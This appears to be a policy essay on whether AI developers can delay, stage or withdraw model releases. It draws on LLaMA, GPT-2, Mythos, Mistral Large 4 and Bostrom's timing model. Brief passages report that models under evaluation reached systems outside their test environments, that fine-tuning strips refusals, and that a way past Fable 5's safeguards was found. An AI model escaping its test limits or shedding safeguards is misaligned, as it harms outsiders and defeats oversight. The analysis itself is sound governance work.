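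Meta sent takedown requests, but could send them only to hosts it could identify. Users had already adapted the models to run on ordinary equipment. Without further help from Meta, the programmer Simon Willison ran a version with 13 billion parameters on a laptop, and someone else ran the largest version, with 65 billion, on a single specialised chip.

Meta had decided to give partners access to the weights in a form they could copy, not to publish them to everyone. That decision probably became irreversible when a researcher who would pass the files on first downloaded them, and nobody at Meta could have recognised that moment when it came. A right to cancel would have been worthless after the first approved download, as well as after the leak.

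In June 2023 Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the leaders of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023), wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. They argued that developers can update centrally hosted models in response to abuse, while a model like LLaMA "will always be available to bad actors". They also asked whether Meta had considered giving researchers access through its own servers instead.

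Stanford researchers took down Alpaca, a chatbot built from LLaMA, shortly after launch because it gave false and troubling answers. They had also held back Alpaca's weights while they talked to Meta, but the LLaMA weights it was built from stayed in circulation.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) finds that people can remove a model's internal controls by fine-tuning it, which means training it further for their own purposes. Controls that a hosting platform applies from outside can survive fine-tuning, but they are absent when someone runs the model at home.

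The leak is much weaker evidence about harm. *Runaway LLaMA* judged at the time that similar open projects had done significantly more good than harm. The senators also accepted that open access helps outsiders study models and find their faults. LLaMA's spread was irreversible, but it may have been beneficial. The case does rule out a plan to publish weights and withdraw them if something goes wrong.

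### Internal use during a delay

If release is hard to undo, a company may delay it to give people time to think. Unless a rule says otherwise, staff can still use the finished model during the delay to write software, run experiments and prepare its successor.

Testing a model before release can cause damage that cancelling the release will not repair. Developers often have to give a model tools, and sometimes a network connection, to find out what it can do. If the barriers around the test fail, the model can affect people who have no connection with the company. In 2026, models that developers were still evaluating reached computer systems outside their test environments.

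Thieves may also copy the weights. According to a 2024 Carnegie Endowment primer, anyone who has the weights can undo the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. In the primer's example of a safety commitment, a developer should not release "or even store" a model that could help build weapons of mass destruction unless it can adequately protect the model. For a developer that cannot, withdrawal means deleting the model, and the time to reconsider is before the training run.

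Thieves can steal a hosted model's weights before or after its release, so delaying the release neither creates nor reduces the risk of theft. But fewer outsiders can discover faults during the delay. ChatGPT's users exposed the problem with GPT-4o in days. Staff who use a model internally may be fewer, more alike and more inclined to trust it.

The order against Fable 5 stopped public access but not all internal use. It covered Anthropic's foreign employees but did not stop American employees from working with the model. Stopping all internal use would have required a broader order.

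A standstill duty must specify what the developer may do with the model during the delay. Locking the weights in secure storage keeps the most options open but provides no new information about the model. Testing it in isolation provides information but adds some risk. Ordinary internal use adds more risk, and may make the model so useful to staff that they resist giving it up. Using the model to help train a successor could defeat the purpose of the delay altogether.

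The law offers little guidance so far. Ansari cites research finding that the European Union's AI Act covers internally used systems with only narrow exceptions, but he considers the Act's practical requirements for running such systems undeveloped.

### What waiting can lose for good

Waiting also has irreversible effects. A company cannot recover the weeks its customers spent without a better product, and a security team that gets a tool late cannot prevent an attack that has already happened. Forrester notes that prominent cybersecurity professionals asked the government to reverse the Fable 5 order.

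A delay may also make a developer lose its lead. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filing for its share listing warns that tighter rules in Western countries could let competitors elsewhere innovate and grow faster. The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the same filing as a claim that the company will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement. Companies list risks liberally in such filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. The warnings show what pressure the company feels, but they do not measure how far a two-week delay would set it back.

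The evidence from the Fable 5 suspension does not provide a good measurement either, because it does not isolate the suspension's effect. The Next Web describes a competitive gap that widened by the day, while Bove thinks the models' return restored the position of two weeks earlier. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45 per cent in the following quarter. thezvi considers this disappointing and blames, among other things, unpopular models, a strong competitor and the rules on keeping Fable users' data.

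The objection is correct that delay always causes some loss, but acting can remove a choice that waiting preserves. A laboratory that waits two weeks before publishing a model's weights loses two weeks of benefits and perhaps some customers, but it can still publish them afterwards. Once it has published them, it can never make them private again. If waiting mistakenly and publishing mistakenly are otherwise equally likely and equally bad, waiting is preferable because it keeps the choice open. How much better it is depends on what the laboratory could learn in the meantime.

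This reply assumes that the loss from waiting is limited. It fails if a short delay would give a rival a lasting advantage, or if people would die without the model. The risk from rivals is smaller when they must wait too. The claim that people would die needs evidence of a particular use, such as helping to repair an unpatched vulnerability, and early access for the people who do that work may meet the need without a general release.

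The objection is weakest against a short wait before publishing weights and strongest against a long wait before a hosted release, because the developer can stop a hosted service later and may learn more from users than from further tests. Successor training is the difficult case because the developer has strong commercial reasons to start at once, and if it does, it may be unable to tell later which parts of the new model it would need to undo.

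## What the chance to withdraw is worth

The chance to withdraw has what economists call option value, the value of keeping a choice open while learning more. Their methods can give a rough idea of how long a laboratory should wait before an irreversible release.

### Why waiting has a value of its own

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher examined decisions to develop natural areas whose future value was unknown. Claude Henry published a closely related argument the same year.

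A planner deciding whether to dam a valley can serve as an example, with invented figures. There is a 90 per cent chance that the valley holds nothing special and the dam brings a gain of 10, and a 10 per cent chance that it holds something irreplaceable and the dam causes a loss of 80. Building now has an expected payoff of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 80 = 1, which is better than never building. But if a year of surveys would show what the valley holds, the planner could wait and build only in the good case, for an expected payoff of 0.9 × 10 = 9. The chance to wait is therefore worth 8, and the planner should take it unless a year's delay would reduce the payoff by more than that.

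The planner need not be risk-averse, because the calculation gives losses no extra weight. Henry warned that planners who replace uncertain outcomes with their average will choose the irreversible act too often.

Waiting has no value if the planner could remove the dam and restore the valley at no cost, would learn nothing from the surveys, or would build regardless of the results. Waiting is also worth less if building is the best way to learn, as releasing the model may be for a hosted AI system.

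Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied the argument to business investment in a 1994 book. In *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, Tewari (2026) summarizes the resulting rule that a firm that cannot recover its investment should normally demand more than a bare expected profit before committing. He also cites a 2026 study by Gandhi and colleagues, which found that firms whose work was more exposed to generative AI reduced their investment after a popular AI assistant came out in late 2022. The study attributes the reduction partly to the value of waiting.

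### How long a wait pays for itself

The same reasoning gives a rough value for a wait of t days before an irreversible release:

V(t) = p·q(t)·(L − w) − (1 − p)·f·(B + w) − d·t

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that the model is harmful | 1% |
| q(t) | Chance of discovering the harm within t days, if the model is harmful | 1 − e^(−0.1t) |
| L | Loss if a harmful model is released | $10bn |
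| w | Cost of withdrawing | $50m |
| f | Chance of a false alarm about a harmless model | 0 |
| B | Benefit lost to a false alarm | $500m |
| d | Cost of each day of delay | $5m |

In the formula, the chance to withdraw is worth the loss that the developer can expect to avoid by catching a harmful model, minus the expected loss from cancelling harmless models and the loss from the delay. The formula omits harmful models that nobody catches because they do the same damage with or without the wait.

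The expression for q(t) represents steady testing with a learning rate of 0.1 a day. If the model is harmful, the developer has about a 50 per cent chance of finding out within 7 days and a 75 per cent chance within 14.

With these invented numbers, the best wait is about seven days and is worth about $15m. A 14-day wait is worth about $5m, and a wait of 16 days or more loses money. Each day of waiting costs $5m, but each day of testing finds less than the one before. The first day prevents an expected loss of about $9.5m, and the fourteenth about $2.6m.

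If λ is the learning rate and there are no false alarms, the best wait is:

t* = (1/λ) · ln(λ·p·(L − w)/d)

If this is zero or negative, the developer should not wait. In the example, waiting is worthwhile only if the learning rate is above about 0.05 a day.

| Change to the example | Best wait | Value of the best wait | Value of 14 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 days | $15m | $5m |
| False-alarm rate of 1% | 7 days | $10m | −$0.5m |
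| Learning rate of 0.02 a day | No wait | 0 | −$46m |
| Learning rate of 1 a day | 3 days | $80m | $30m |
| Chance of harm of 2% | 14 days | $80m | $80m |
| Delay costs $2.5m a day | 14 days | $40m | $40m |
| Developer cancels only half the harmful releases it discovers | No wait | 0 | −$33m |

Waiting is pointless when learning is very slow, and a short wait is enough when learning is very fast. If only the learning rate changes, the best wait never exceeds about 7.3 days, so 14 days is too long at any learning rate. A 14-day wait becomes about right if the chance of harm doubles or the daily loss from waiting halves.

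Faster testing is worth much more than extra days. Raising the learning rate from 0.1 to 1 a day increases the value of the best waiting period from $15m to $80m and shortens that period by four days. A laboratory could test faster by preparing its tests before the period starts and giving outside testers access on the first day.

False alarms can cancel out the benefit, because 99 out of 100 models in the example are harmless. At a false-alarm rate of about 2.8 per cent, even the seven-day wait has no net benefit. The formula uses the same rate for every length of wait. In practice, more tests would probably produce more false alarms, which would reduce the value of long waits.

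The last row of the table matters most for a withdrawal right. If the developer cancels only half of the releases it finds to be harmful, no waiting period is worthwhile. A board that was reluctant to reverse its own decisions could therefore gain little from delaying a release.

The result also depends on whose losses count. The $10bn in the example includes harm to people outside the company. If the company expected to bear only $1bn of it, no wait would be profitable, because the first day of delay would cost $5m and have an expected saving of less than $1m. The company would choose to wait only if it expected to bear more than half of the loss.

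A hosted release similarly justifies a shorter wait, because L should include only the damage done before the developer switches the model off. If that damage were $1bn instead of $10bn, the example would again support releasing at once.

Nobody knows p or L for a new frontier model, and small changes to either can make a sensible wait wasteful, so the formula is more useful for comparing ways to run a withdrawal period than for choosing its exact length.

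### When to launch superintelligence

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) considers a similar trade-off in a much larger decision. He asks when people should launch superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans, if it might kill everyone but might also end most disease and ageing. He compares launching it to having risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

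In the simplest version, people now alive have an average of 40 years left. A successful launch would reduce everyone's risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching at once gives people more expected years than never launching as long as:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97 per cent, but the limit depends heavily on the assumed gain in life expectancy. If success extended life expectancy only to 60 years, the same calculation would give a limit of 33 per cent.

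People can also launch later, after safety research has reduced the risk. Meanwhile, about 2.5 per cent of those now alive die each year in the model. Let m₀ be the death rate before launch, m₁ the death rate after a successful launch, and r the rate at which research reduces the risk. The best time to launch is when the remaining risk falls to:

(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

Suppose the risk starts at 50 per cent. If research reduces it by 1 per cent a year, the best choice under the formula is to launch immediately, because people would die faster than the risk fell. At 10 per cent a year, the best wait is about nine years, and at 50 per cent a year it is about four. As in the example with invented numbers, both very slow and very fast progress lead to shorter waits than moderate progress. The risk can still be high at the recommended launch date. After the nine-year wait at 10 per cent a year, it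 is about 19 per cent.

### Safety gains that come early

Bostrom then drops the assumption that safety improves at a constant rate. His more detailed version splits the time before launch into two periods, before and after artificial general intelligence (AGI) first becomes available. He does not define AGI precisely, but the term usually means an AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

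Before that moment, in phase 1, researchers can study only weaker systems, so progress is moderate. Afterwards they can examine the real system, test it under controlled conditions and perhaps use it to speed up safety work. Bostrom expects rapid gains at first, followed by diminishing returns:

- **Phase 2a** lasts 3.6 months, and the risk falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year.
- **Phase 2b** lasts a year, and the rate drops to 25 per cent.
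- **Phase 2c** lasts five years, at 5 or 10 per cent a year depending on the scenario.
- **Phase 2d** has no end, and the risk falls by 2 per cent a year.

If the risk is 20 per cent when AGI becomes available, it drops to about 14 per cent by the end of phase 2a and about 10 per cent by the end of phase 2b. It then falls more slowly, to about 8 per cent after the five years of phase 2c.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* calculates the best pause after AGI becomes available in eight scenarios. It gives less weight to later years, treats life after a successful launch as twice as good as life now, and assumes some risk aversion. The four scenarios below assume progress of 5 per cent a year in phases 1 and 2c. The percentages at the top are the risk of catastrophe from launching today.

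| AGI becomes available | 1% | 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | No pause | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 6.3 years |
| In 5 years | No pause | 3.6 months | 9.4 months | 1.3 years | 2.2 years | 5.7 years |
| In 10 years | No pause | 1.2 months | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
| In 20 years | No pause | No pause | 3.6 months | 11.1 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |

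Most of the pauses last between a few months and a little over a year. But the most common results, 3.6 months, 1.3 years and 6.3 years, match the ends of phases 2a, 2b and 2c. Waiting is worthwhile while progress is fast and often stops being worthwhile when it slows, so the results largely reproduce the phase lengths that Bostrom chose. He chose these lengths as illustrations and did not derive them from data.

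The best length for a pause also depends on the death rate during it. If ordinary death rates doubled once AGI was available, perhaps because weaker AI systems had made war or bioweapons more likely, the best pause in the first scenario would fall from 1.3 years to 6.6 months at a 20 per cent risk. If medicine reduced death rates to the level expected after a successful launch, the best pause at an 80 per cent risk would rise from 6.3 years to 18 years. It would be almost 34 years for people who gave more weight to the distant future.

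When people can also choose how fast to develop AGI, the best strategy in the model is often to reach it sooner and then pause. Bostrom's slogan for this is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". A developer could easily use the first half as an excuse to hurry and then not pause, but the argument for hurrying fails if the pause never happens.

The case for a late pause also depends on researchers being able to study the finished system safely, but even internal use may be irreversible. Bostrom's argument therefore better supports a pause to test the system in isolation than one that delays only the public launch.

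### A fixed date or a response to tests

So far the model assumes that people know how dangerous the system is. Bostrom also examines a version in which the initial risk could be any of seven equally likely values from 1 to 99 per cent. Researchers run a test each time their work has reduced the risk by another fifth. The system's chance of failing the test equals its risk of catastrophe, so a pass makes a 95 per cent risk much less likely but does little to distinguish a risk of 10 per cent from one of 20.

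After each result, the decision-maker updates their estimate of the risk and either launches or keeps waiting. In all eight scenarios of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, this policy does better on average than the best launch date fixed in advance. In one scenario, it delays the average launch from 3.9 years to about 5 and reduces the risk at launch from 22.9 to 20.6 per cent. In another, it brings the average launch forward by about two years and raises the risk from 15.4 to 16.9 per cent.

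In this model, a policy that can respond to tests should never do worse than a fixed date, because testing adds no downside and the decision-maker can ignore the results. The improvement is small, between 0.06 and 3.58 per cent of expected utility (the model's measure of how good the outcomes are). Bostrom attributes the small improvement mainly to the infrequent, insensitive tests he assumed, and adds that better tests could also guide safety research. He stresses that testing has value only if the people in charge are willing and able to act on the results.

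A cooling-off period with a fixed end provides part of this advantage. The holder of the withdrawal right can stop the release after a bad result, but cannot bring it forward after a good one or get more time after an unclear one. Letting the holder extend the period once would come closer to Bostrom's policy.

Unlimited extensions could also lead to endless delay. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who intends to get into cold water but keeps deciding to wait a little longer. Even without such weakness of will, each new group of decision-makers could have its own reasons to postpone. He thinks competition would probably prevent endless delay, but a single dominant developer or an international body might have no competitors.

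The model is too coarse for evaluating a delay as short as Anthropic's 14 days. Even at the rate assumed for phase 2a, the risk would fall by only about 5% in two weeks, and the first test would come after about ten weeks. A real laboratory can run many tests in two weeks, and most of its AI models will be much less consequential than superintelligence.

Bostrom also lists ways pauses can do harm. People may pause too early, see no benefit and refuse to pause again when it matters. Work may move to less careful developers or into secret military programmes. Computers and algorithms may keep improving, so AI advances abruptly when the pause ends. A temporary pause may become permanent. A short wait with a fixed end mostly avoids this last danger and gives work less time to move elsewhere, though a rival can still use the time to catch up.

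### Whose interests the model counts

Bostrom takes a person-affecting view, which here means counting only the interests of people who already exist. On this view, extinction is bad because it kills everyone alive, but the absence of future generations adds nothing to the loss. He leaves the alternative, which also counts people who might exist later, for future work.

This choice greatly affects the results. Someone who cares only about whether humanity survives would not count individual deaths as a harm of waiting. They would replace the 2.5 per cent death rate with the yearly chance of extinction from other causes, set here at 0.2 per cent purely for illustration. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, they would wait about 31 years instead of nine and launch at a risk of about 2 per cent instead of 19.

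In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom objects strongly to Bostrom leaving future generations out of his analysis. He points out that Bostrom's earlier work helped to found longtermism, the view that the welfare of people in the far future matters greatly. He calls Bostrom's explicit restriction to existing people a "deniability clause" because it would let Bostrom disown a reckless recommendation as the result of just one perspective. Bostrom writes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, but Haggstrom replies that researchers are responsible for what they choose to publish first, especially if politicians may take it literally.

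Haggstrom also objects that Bostrom's model mostly measures people's well-being and ignores many of their preferences. Bostrom considers people's concern for their families, but he thinks concern for children and for ageing parents may roughly cancel out. Haggstrom replies that many people, himself included, also care about generations not yet born. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000. He offers no survey to support this, but Bostrom's model does not show that people would accept the gamble either.

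Haggstrom's third complaint is that Bostrom says nothing about consent. Haggstrom admits that requiring everyone on Earth to agree might be too much, since it would amount to a ban, but he would ask for the support of a solid majority of the world's population. The surgery comparison is weak here because a patient normally decides whether to have the operation, whereas whoever launched the AI would be deciding for billions of people, including those who would refuse.

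Even within Bostrom's view, people's interests differ, because someone old or seriously ill has less time to wait for a safer launch than someone young and healthy. No single length of pause suits everyone, so whoever holds a withdrawal right will be choosing between groups as well as assessing evidence.

These objections damage Bostrom's case for accepting high risks much more than his case for pausing. Counting future generations makes extinction worse and normally justifies a longer pause. Under his calculation, people now alive have an enormous reason to hurry, but a pause is still better in most cases where the initial risk is 5 per cent or more. His arguments for learning from the finished system and responding to tests do not depend on the person-affecting view.

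### Trying a small version first

A decision-maker can also run a pilot, which provides information without full commitment. Tewari, who works at a venture capital firm, models a company deciding whether to adopt AI. The company can deploy AI fully now, run a pilot or wait. If it waits or runs a pilot, it sees how much AI has improved before deciding whether to pay for full deployment.

Suppose full deployment costs 100, and next year AI will be worth either 80 or 140 to the company, with equal probability (the figures are invented). A company that waits will deploy only in the good case, so its expected gain is 20. Now suppose a pilot would make its staff 25% better at using AI, raising the two values to 100 and 175. The expected gain becomes 37.5, so the pilot is worth running if it costs less than 17.5. In Tewari's model, a pilot is better than waiting exactly when the expected value of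 the skills it builds exceeds its cost.

Greater uncertainty does not necessarily favour doing nothing. If next year's value could be either 60 or 160, the average would be the same, but the expected gain from waiting would rise to 30 and the gain with a pilot to 50, because both leave the company free to decline in the bad case. Tewari shows that extra uncertainty of this kind does not change the value of immediate deployment, because the company has already committed to accepting either outcome.

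Faster progress can also be a reason to delay full deployment. A company that builds its systems around today's AI may capture only part of later improvements unless it rebuilds them. Suppose the company would learn nothing from early use and has an 80 per cent chance of adopting AI later if it waits. Faster progress then makes waiting more attractive relative to deployment unless today's system captures at least 80 per cent of the improvement. Tewari calls this the "AI waiting paradox". The effect is weaker if the system is easy to upgrade or if the company learns a lot from using it.

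The model covers AI customers, not developers, and leaves out competition and harm to outsiders. Two of its conditions still apply to a developer considering a limited release. The first is that the company can abandon the pilot and lose no more than the pilot's cost. A hosted preview may come close to meeting this condition, but giving partners weights they can copy does not, as Meta found with LLaMA.

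The other condition is that the lessons carry over to full-scale use. Tewari argues that advice to start small is incomplete without this condition. OpenAI's small trial of its GPT-4o update, for instance, did not reveal the problem that appeared after launch. A useful pilot needs users and tasks that resemble those of the full release, and someone must look for the harms that satisfied users will not report.

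A good pilot can be worth more than a longer wait. In the earlier example with invented numbers, raising the learning rate from 0.1 to 1 a day increased the value of the best wait by about $65m. A pilot that achieved this would be worthwhile if it cost less than that, including the expected harm to participants.

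## Committing in stages

Staged commitment splits one large decision into smaller ones, with the option to stop after any of them. A pilot is a simple example. A laboratory that hopes to publish a model's weights could first use the model internally, then give a few partners access, then host it for everyone. The stages are separated by gates, where the laboratory decides whether to continue.

Staged commitment accepts some irreversible effects at each stage to get evidence that only use can provide, whereas a cooling-off period delays the effects of a decision while someone reconsiders it. If a developer first releases a model to 50 partner organisations, the partners will act on its answers, and nobody can undo that. But a fault that reaches 50 organisations normally does less harm than one that reaches 500 million people.

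Gates also differ from cooling-off periods in what happens if nobody acts. The model stays at its current stage, whereas a decision in a cooling-off period usually takes effect. A developer gives up the protection of a gate when it announces every stage's date at the start, because stopping then means breaking a promise.

### What each stage can show

| Stage | Evidence it can provide | Cost of going no further |
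|---|---|---|
| Part of a training run | Test scores of the unfinished model, and how fast they are rising | The computing time spent so far |
| Internal use | How the model behaves on long tasks with real tools | Most of the training bill, with no sales to pay for it |
| Selected partners | What experts can do with the model in their own systems | Sales to everyone else, and complaints from those left out |
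| General hosted release | Faults and misuse that appear only among many ordinary users | Little, if the service continues and only the weights stay private |
| Open weights | What people can build from the model or remove from it | The developer can no longer stop |

Stopping costs least early in development. A developer that tests saved copies of a model during training can end the run before paying for the rest of it. But these tests give only a rough idea of the finished model, which may gain abilities late in training.

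Selected partners are better at finding out what a skilled attacker could do than at finding harm to ordinary users. A group of cybersecurity companies might never have noticed that GPT-4o flattered people. A general hosted release can reveal that kind of harm. It provides weaker evidence about open weights, because the developer's filters and monitoring shape everything that users see, and people who download a model can run it without them.

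The last gate therefore needs its own tests. *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, from Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies, academics and civil society groups, recommends checking before release whether people could later get around a model's safety features, for instance by training it further. Developers with a phased rollout should return to the guidance at each stage.

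Several gates are not necessarily safer than one. If each of four gates had an independent 50 per cent chance of catching a dangerous model, together they would catch about 94 per cent of them. But if the same team ran the same tests each time, the four gates might catch little more than the first alone.

### GPT-2 in four sizes

OpenAI carried out the best-known early staged release in 2019 with GPT-2, a model that continued whatever text a user gave it. In February the company published only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters, because it feared that people would use the largest to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It published versions with 355 million parameters in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November. After each of the first three releases, OpenAI could still withhold the larger versions, though it could not take back what it had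 already published.

Outside researchers studied the larger versions in the meantime. In a survey by researchers at Cornell University, readers gave text from the 355-million version a credibility score of 6.07 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the largest. OpenAI built a detector that recognised the largest version's text about 95 per cent of the time, but considered it too unreliable to use alone. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute found that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. In November OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

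That finding was weak support for the final step because the public had used only the smaller versions, and people who generate spam don't usually say how they did it. OpenAI explained what it was studying but does not seem to have said in advance which result would end the sequence.

Many researchers thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger to attract attention, and complained that academics could not check claims about a model they did not have. In August 2019 two recent graduates of Brown University published their own version with 1.5 billion parameters, trained with about $50,000 worth of free cloud computing. By the time OpenAI reached the final stage of its release, withholding the full model would have protected very little.

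### Mythos Preview and Astra

In April 2026, Anthropic did not generally release Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software faults. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic published a 244-page model card describing the model and its test results, its first for a model it was not offering commercially. It gave access to a consortium called Project Glasswing, which included Amazon Web Services, so that members could strengthen existing code.

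In a statement Willison quotes, Anthropic said it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, although it eventually wanted users to be able to deploy models of this class safely. It said it would test new safeguards on an upcoming Opus model, which it considered less risky. Willison, who was not among the trusted partners, accepted the delay because he found the risks credible and thought trusted teams should have time to address them first.

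Trying safeguards on a weaker model first limits the harm if they fail. The lessons may not fully apply to a stronger model, because it attracts more determined attackers. Within three days of the release of Fable 5, the public counterpart of Mythos 5, the government learned of a way past its safeguards.

Access to the Mythos models widened slowly. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists an announcement expanding Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations. Mythos 5 then went to a small group of vetted partners, and its successor, Mythos 5.1, was also limited to a small set of vetted organisations. Anthropic had said it hoped to open Mythos 5 more broadly, but its statement gave no date. Without a date, customers have less reason to treat the next stage as a promise.

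OpenAI moved much faster with GPT-6 Astra. On 3 September 2026 it announced that the model would go first to a limited set of organisations and then to paying ChatGPT users "over the coming days". A few days is long enough to notice an obvious fault but probably too short for organisations to learn how a model behaves in their daily work. OpenAI also set a more durable limit. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of testers has the full cyber capabilities. GPT-5.6 had also begun with a limited preview, in that case at the government's request.

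### Three weeks before Mistral Large 4's weights

Mistral announced both stages of Mistral Large 4's release together. Journal du Net's *Mistral dévoile Mistral Large 4 et sa recette magique* reported on 6 October 2026 that the model was opening that day as a hosted preview, with the weights planned for 27 October. Mistral monitored the preview and automatically blocked malicious requests. It gave leading cybersecurity companies and state authorities a separate private service for deeper tests of the model's cyber abilities.

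Mistral released the weights on 29 October, two days after the planned date, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*. The release still met Mistral's promise to publish them by the end of the month, which The Tribune reported in *Mistral launches 1-trillion-parameter Large 4 model, plans open-weight release by month-end*. The news reports do not explain the delay.

There are some signs that Mistral used the three weeks to test and revise the model. ITPro's *Meet Le Chonk* reported that the weights would follow once security tests were complete. CNA's *Mistral AI publicly releases Large 4, targets cybersecurity users* described the released version as an upgrade that followed testing with governments and corporate users. According to news.at, Mistral also conceded that the model could make real attacks easier and said it had adapted the safeguards accordingly.

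However, none of these reports mentions a test result that would have kept the weights private, or anyone with the power to withhold them. On the day of the preview, Mistral AI's *Changelog* (2026) stated, "Open weights are coming soon." Pierre Stock, the company's vice-president of science, presented irreversibility as an advantage, telling Journal du Net that with copies all over the internet, nobody could ever cut off access to the model. Mistral could have cancelled the release, but it apparently used the interval to test and improve a model it had already decided to release.

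The model was also still changing during the tests. Mistral said on 6 October that the training run behind the preview was "still in flight", and three weeks later it published an upgraded version. Tests of the earlier version could provide only indirect evidence about the one that people downloaded. A developer could avoid this by finalizing the weights before the last stage of testing and not changing them afterwards.

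Mistral reports that the released model refuses 96.6 per cent of malicious requests about cyberattacks, the highest measured rate among open models. It still fails to refuse about one in 30. The figure describes the model as Mistral published it, but the licence permits further training, which can remove such refusals.

Mistral replies that defenders need a model that nobody can ration. Guillaume Lample, its chief scientist, said that customers sometimes had little or no access to closed models and so could not use them for defence. Mistral says that its model solved 93 per cent of the exercises in Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, and that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored near zero because they refused parts of the work. Defenders could get some of this benefit without the weights being published, since Mistral was already giving those it had vetted a private service. But they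 would have depended on Mistral to keep it running, and unvetted defenders would have gained less.

### When stages do not amount to an option

Writers on business strategy often describe a series of small investments as a "real option". The name comes from financial options, which give their owner the right, but no duty, to buy or sell something later at a set price. Adner and Levinthal (2004), in *What Is Not a Real Option*, argue that many such series are not real options. Investing in stages limits a firm's losses only if the firm can stop paying and would do so after bad news.

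The owner of a financial option can decide easily because the option's value is visible in the market, the owner can't change the quality of the underlying share, and the option expires on a known date. A firm developing a technology, by contrast, can keep improving it, looking for other customers and moving the deadline. The firm can demonstrate that a project has succeeded but never prove that it would fail with more time and money, a problem Adner and Levinthal call the "impossibility of proving failure".

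A worrying test result puts an AI developer in a similar position. Staff can nearly always propose another filter or another round of training, and sometimes that will fix the problem. If the model then passes, it may be hard to tell whether they have removed the danger or only trained the model to do well on that test.

Adner and Levinthal add that executives and project teams see stopping differently. An executive with many projects can accept losing one, while the careers of the team working on it may suffer. Managers at innovative firms told them about one company with a "death row" of projects that it had formally agreed to end but that kept going. An AI laboratory may find it even harder to stop a project, because much of its business can depend on a single flagship model, and its executives may be as attached to that model as the team is.

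One proposed remedy is to fix a project's milestones, deadlines and permitted scope before it starts. The drawback of strict rules is that a firm will drop some projects that missed their original aim but uncovered something valuable.

McGrath, Ferrier and Mendelow, in *Real Options as Engines of Choice and Heterogeneity*, think this puts too much weight on abandonment. A firm can also delay a project, change its size or turn it to another use. Rules written at the start reflect only what people knew then, and a firm's understanding of its test results will change as it learns. McGrath and colleagues accept that organisations tend to cling to failing projects, but regard criteria fixed in advance as one of many ways to end them. Adner and Levinthal (2004), in *Real options and real tradeoffs*, reply that their critics treat a strategic trade-off as a simple problem of implementation.

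The broader view of flexibility fits hosted models well. When Anthropic decided against a general release of Mythos, it limited access, tried its safeguards elsewhere and sold a more restricted model to the public instead of abandoning the work. A developer loses this flexibility once it publishes the weights. Before then, it can delay the release or change the model, but if the danger remains, only refusing to publish works. Adner and Levinthal's standard therefore seems right for the decision to publish weights.

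Tewari cites their article for the conditions a real option must meet: a credible right, a limited loss and a meaningful decision later. Until 29 October, Mistral's preview limited what the company could lose control of. It is much less clear that the company still had a meaningful decision to make.

### Where developers have stopped

If staged investments really work as options, firms that use them should abandon projects earlier and more often than other firms, according to Adner and Levinthal. Outsiders can hardly apply this test to AI laboratories, because a model that a laboratory abandons during training may never become public knowledge. The known stops come mostly from later stages:

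- **After internal tests:** OpenAI shelved the planned public release of GPT-6.1 Astra.
- **After access for partners:** Anthropic did not plan a general release of Mythos Preview.
- **After hosted release:** OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o update, and Stanford researchers took down Alpaca, whose weights they had not published. The suspension of Fable 5 belongs here only in part, since Anthropic was responding to a government order.

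The open-weight releases went ahead. OpenAI published all four sizes of GPT-2, and Mistral published its weights almost on schedule. Meta never got to make a final release decision on LLaMA because the weights leaked first. These cases are too few to calculate how often developers stop, but they show that developers sometimes stop while they still control the model.

In most of the commercial cases, the developer had another model to offer. OpenAI could restore the previous GPT-4o, and Anthropic kept selling its Opus models while it held back Mythos Preview. A laboratory that has already switched off its old model, or has promised investors that the new one will pay for its next round of computers, would find it much harder to withhold or withdraw the new model.

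Past spending adds to the pressure. Some of it is psychological, as in Staw's experiment on escalating commitment, but even a rational developer has less reason to stop once the money is spent. Suppose a model costs $1bn to train and will bring in $1.5bn (the figures are invented). If a test before training reveals a danger that would cost the company an expected $700m in damages, the project would lose $200m and the company should cancel it. If the same result arrives after training, the $1bn is already spent and release would still bring in $800m after damages, so the company goes ahead.

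The danger is the same in both cases, and only the timing of the news differs. A safety standard that a company sets before training can therefore be stricter than the one it would choose afterwards, which is a reason to write the standard down early and let someone outside the project apply it.

Customers' expectations have a similar effect. Lample had said that Mistral would give customers a model they owned and could use without limit. A hosted service alone would not have kept that promise. The company also described Large 4 as the first milestone after a €3bn funding round and intended to make it the default model in all its products. Each successful stage adds people who are counting on the next one, including many who have seen no sign of danger.

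### The argument for releasing gradually

OpenAI has long defended what it calls iterative deployment, which means releasing a series of increasingly capable systems and learning from each. On this view, schools, companies and governments adapt better to a succession of modest changes than to one powerful system that a laboratory has withheld for years. Releasing a system also reveals faults that its developers would not have thought to test for, as happened with OpenAI's GPT-4o update.

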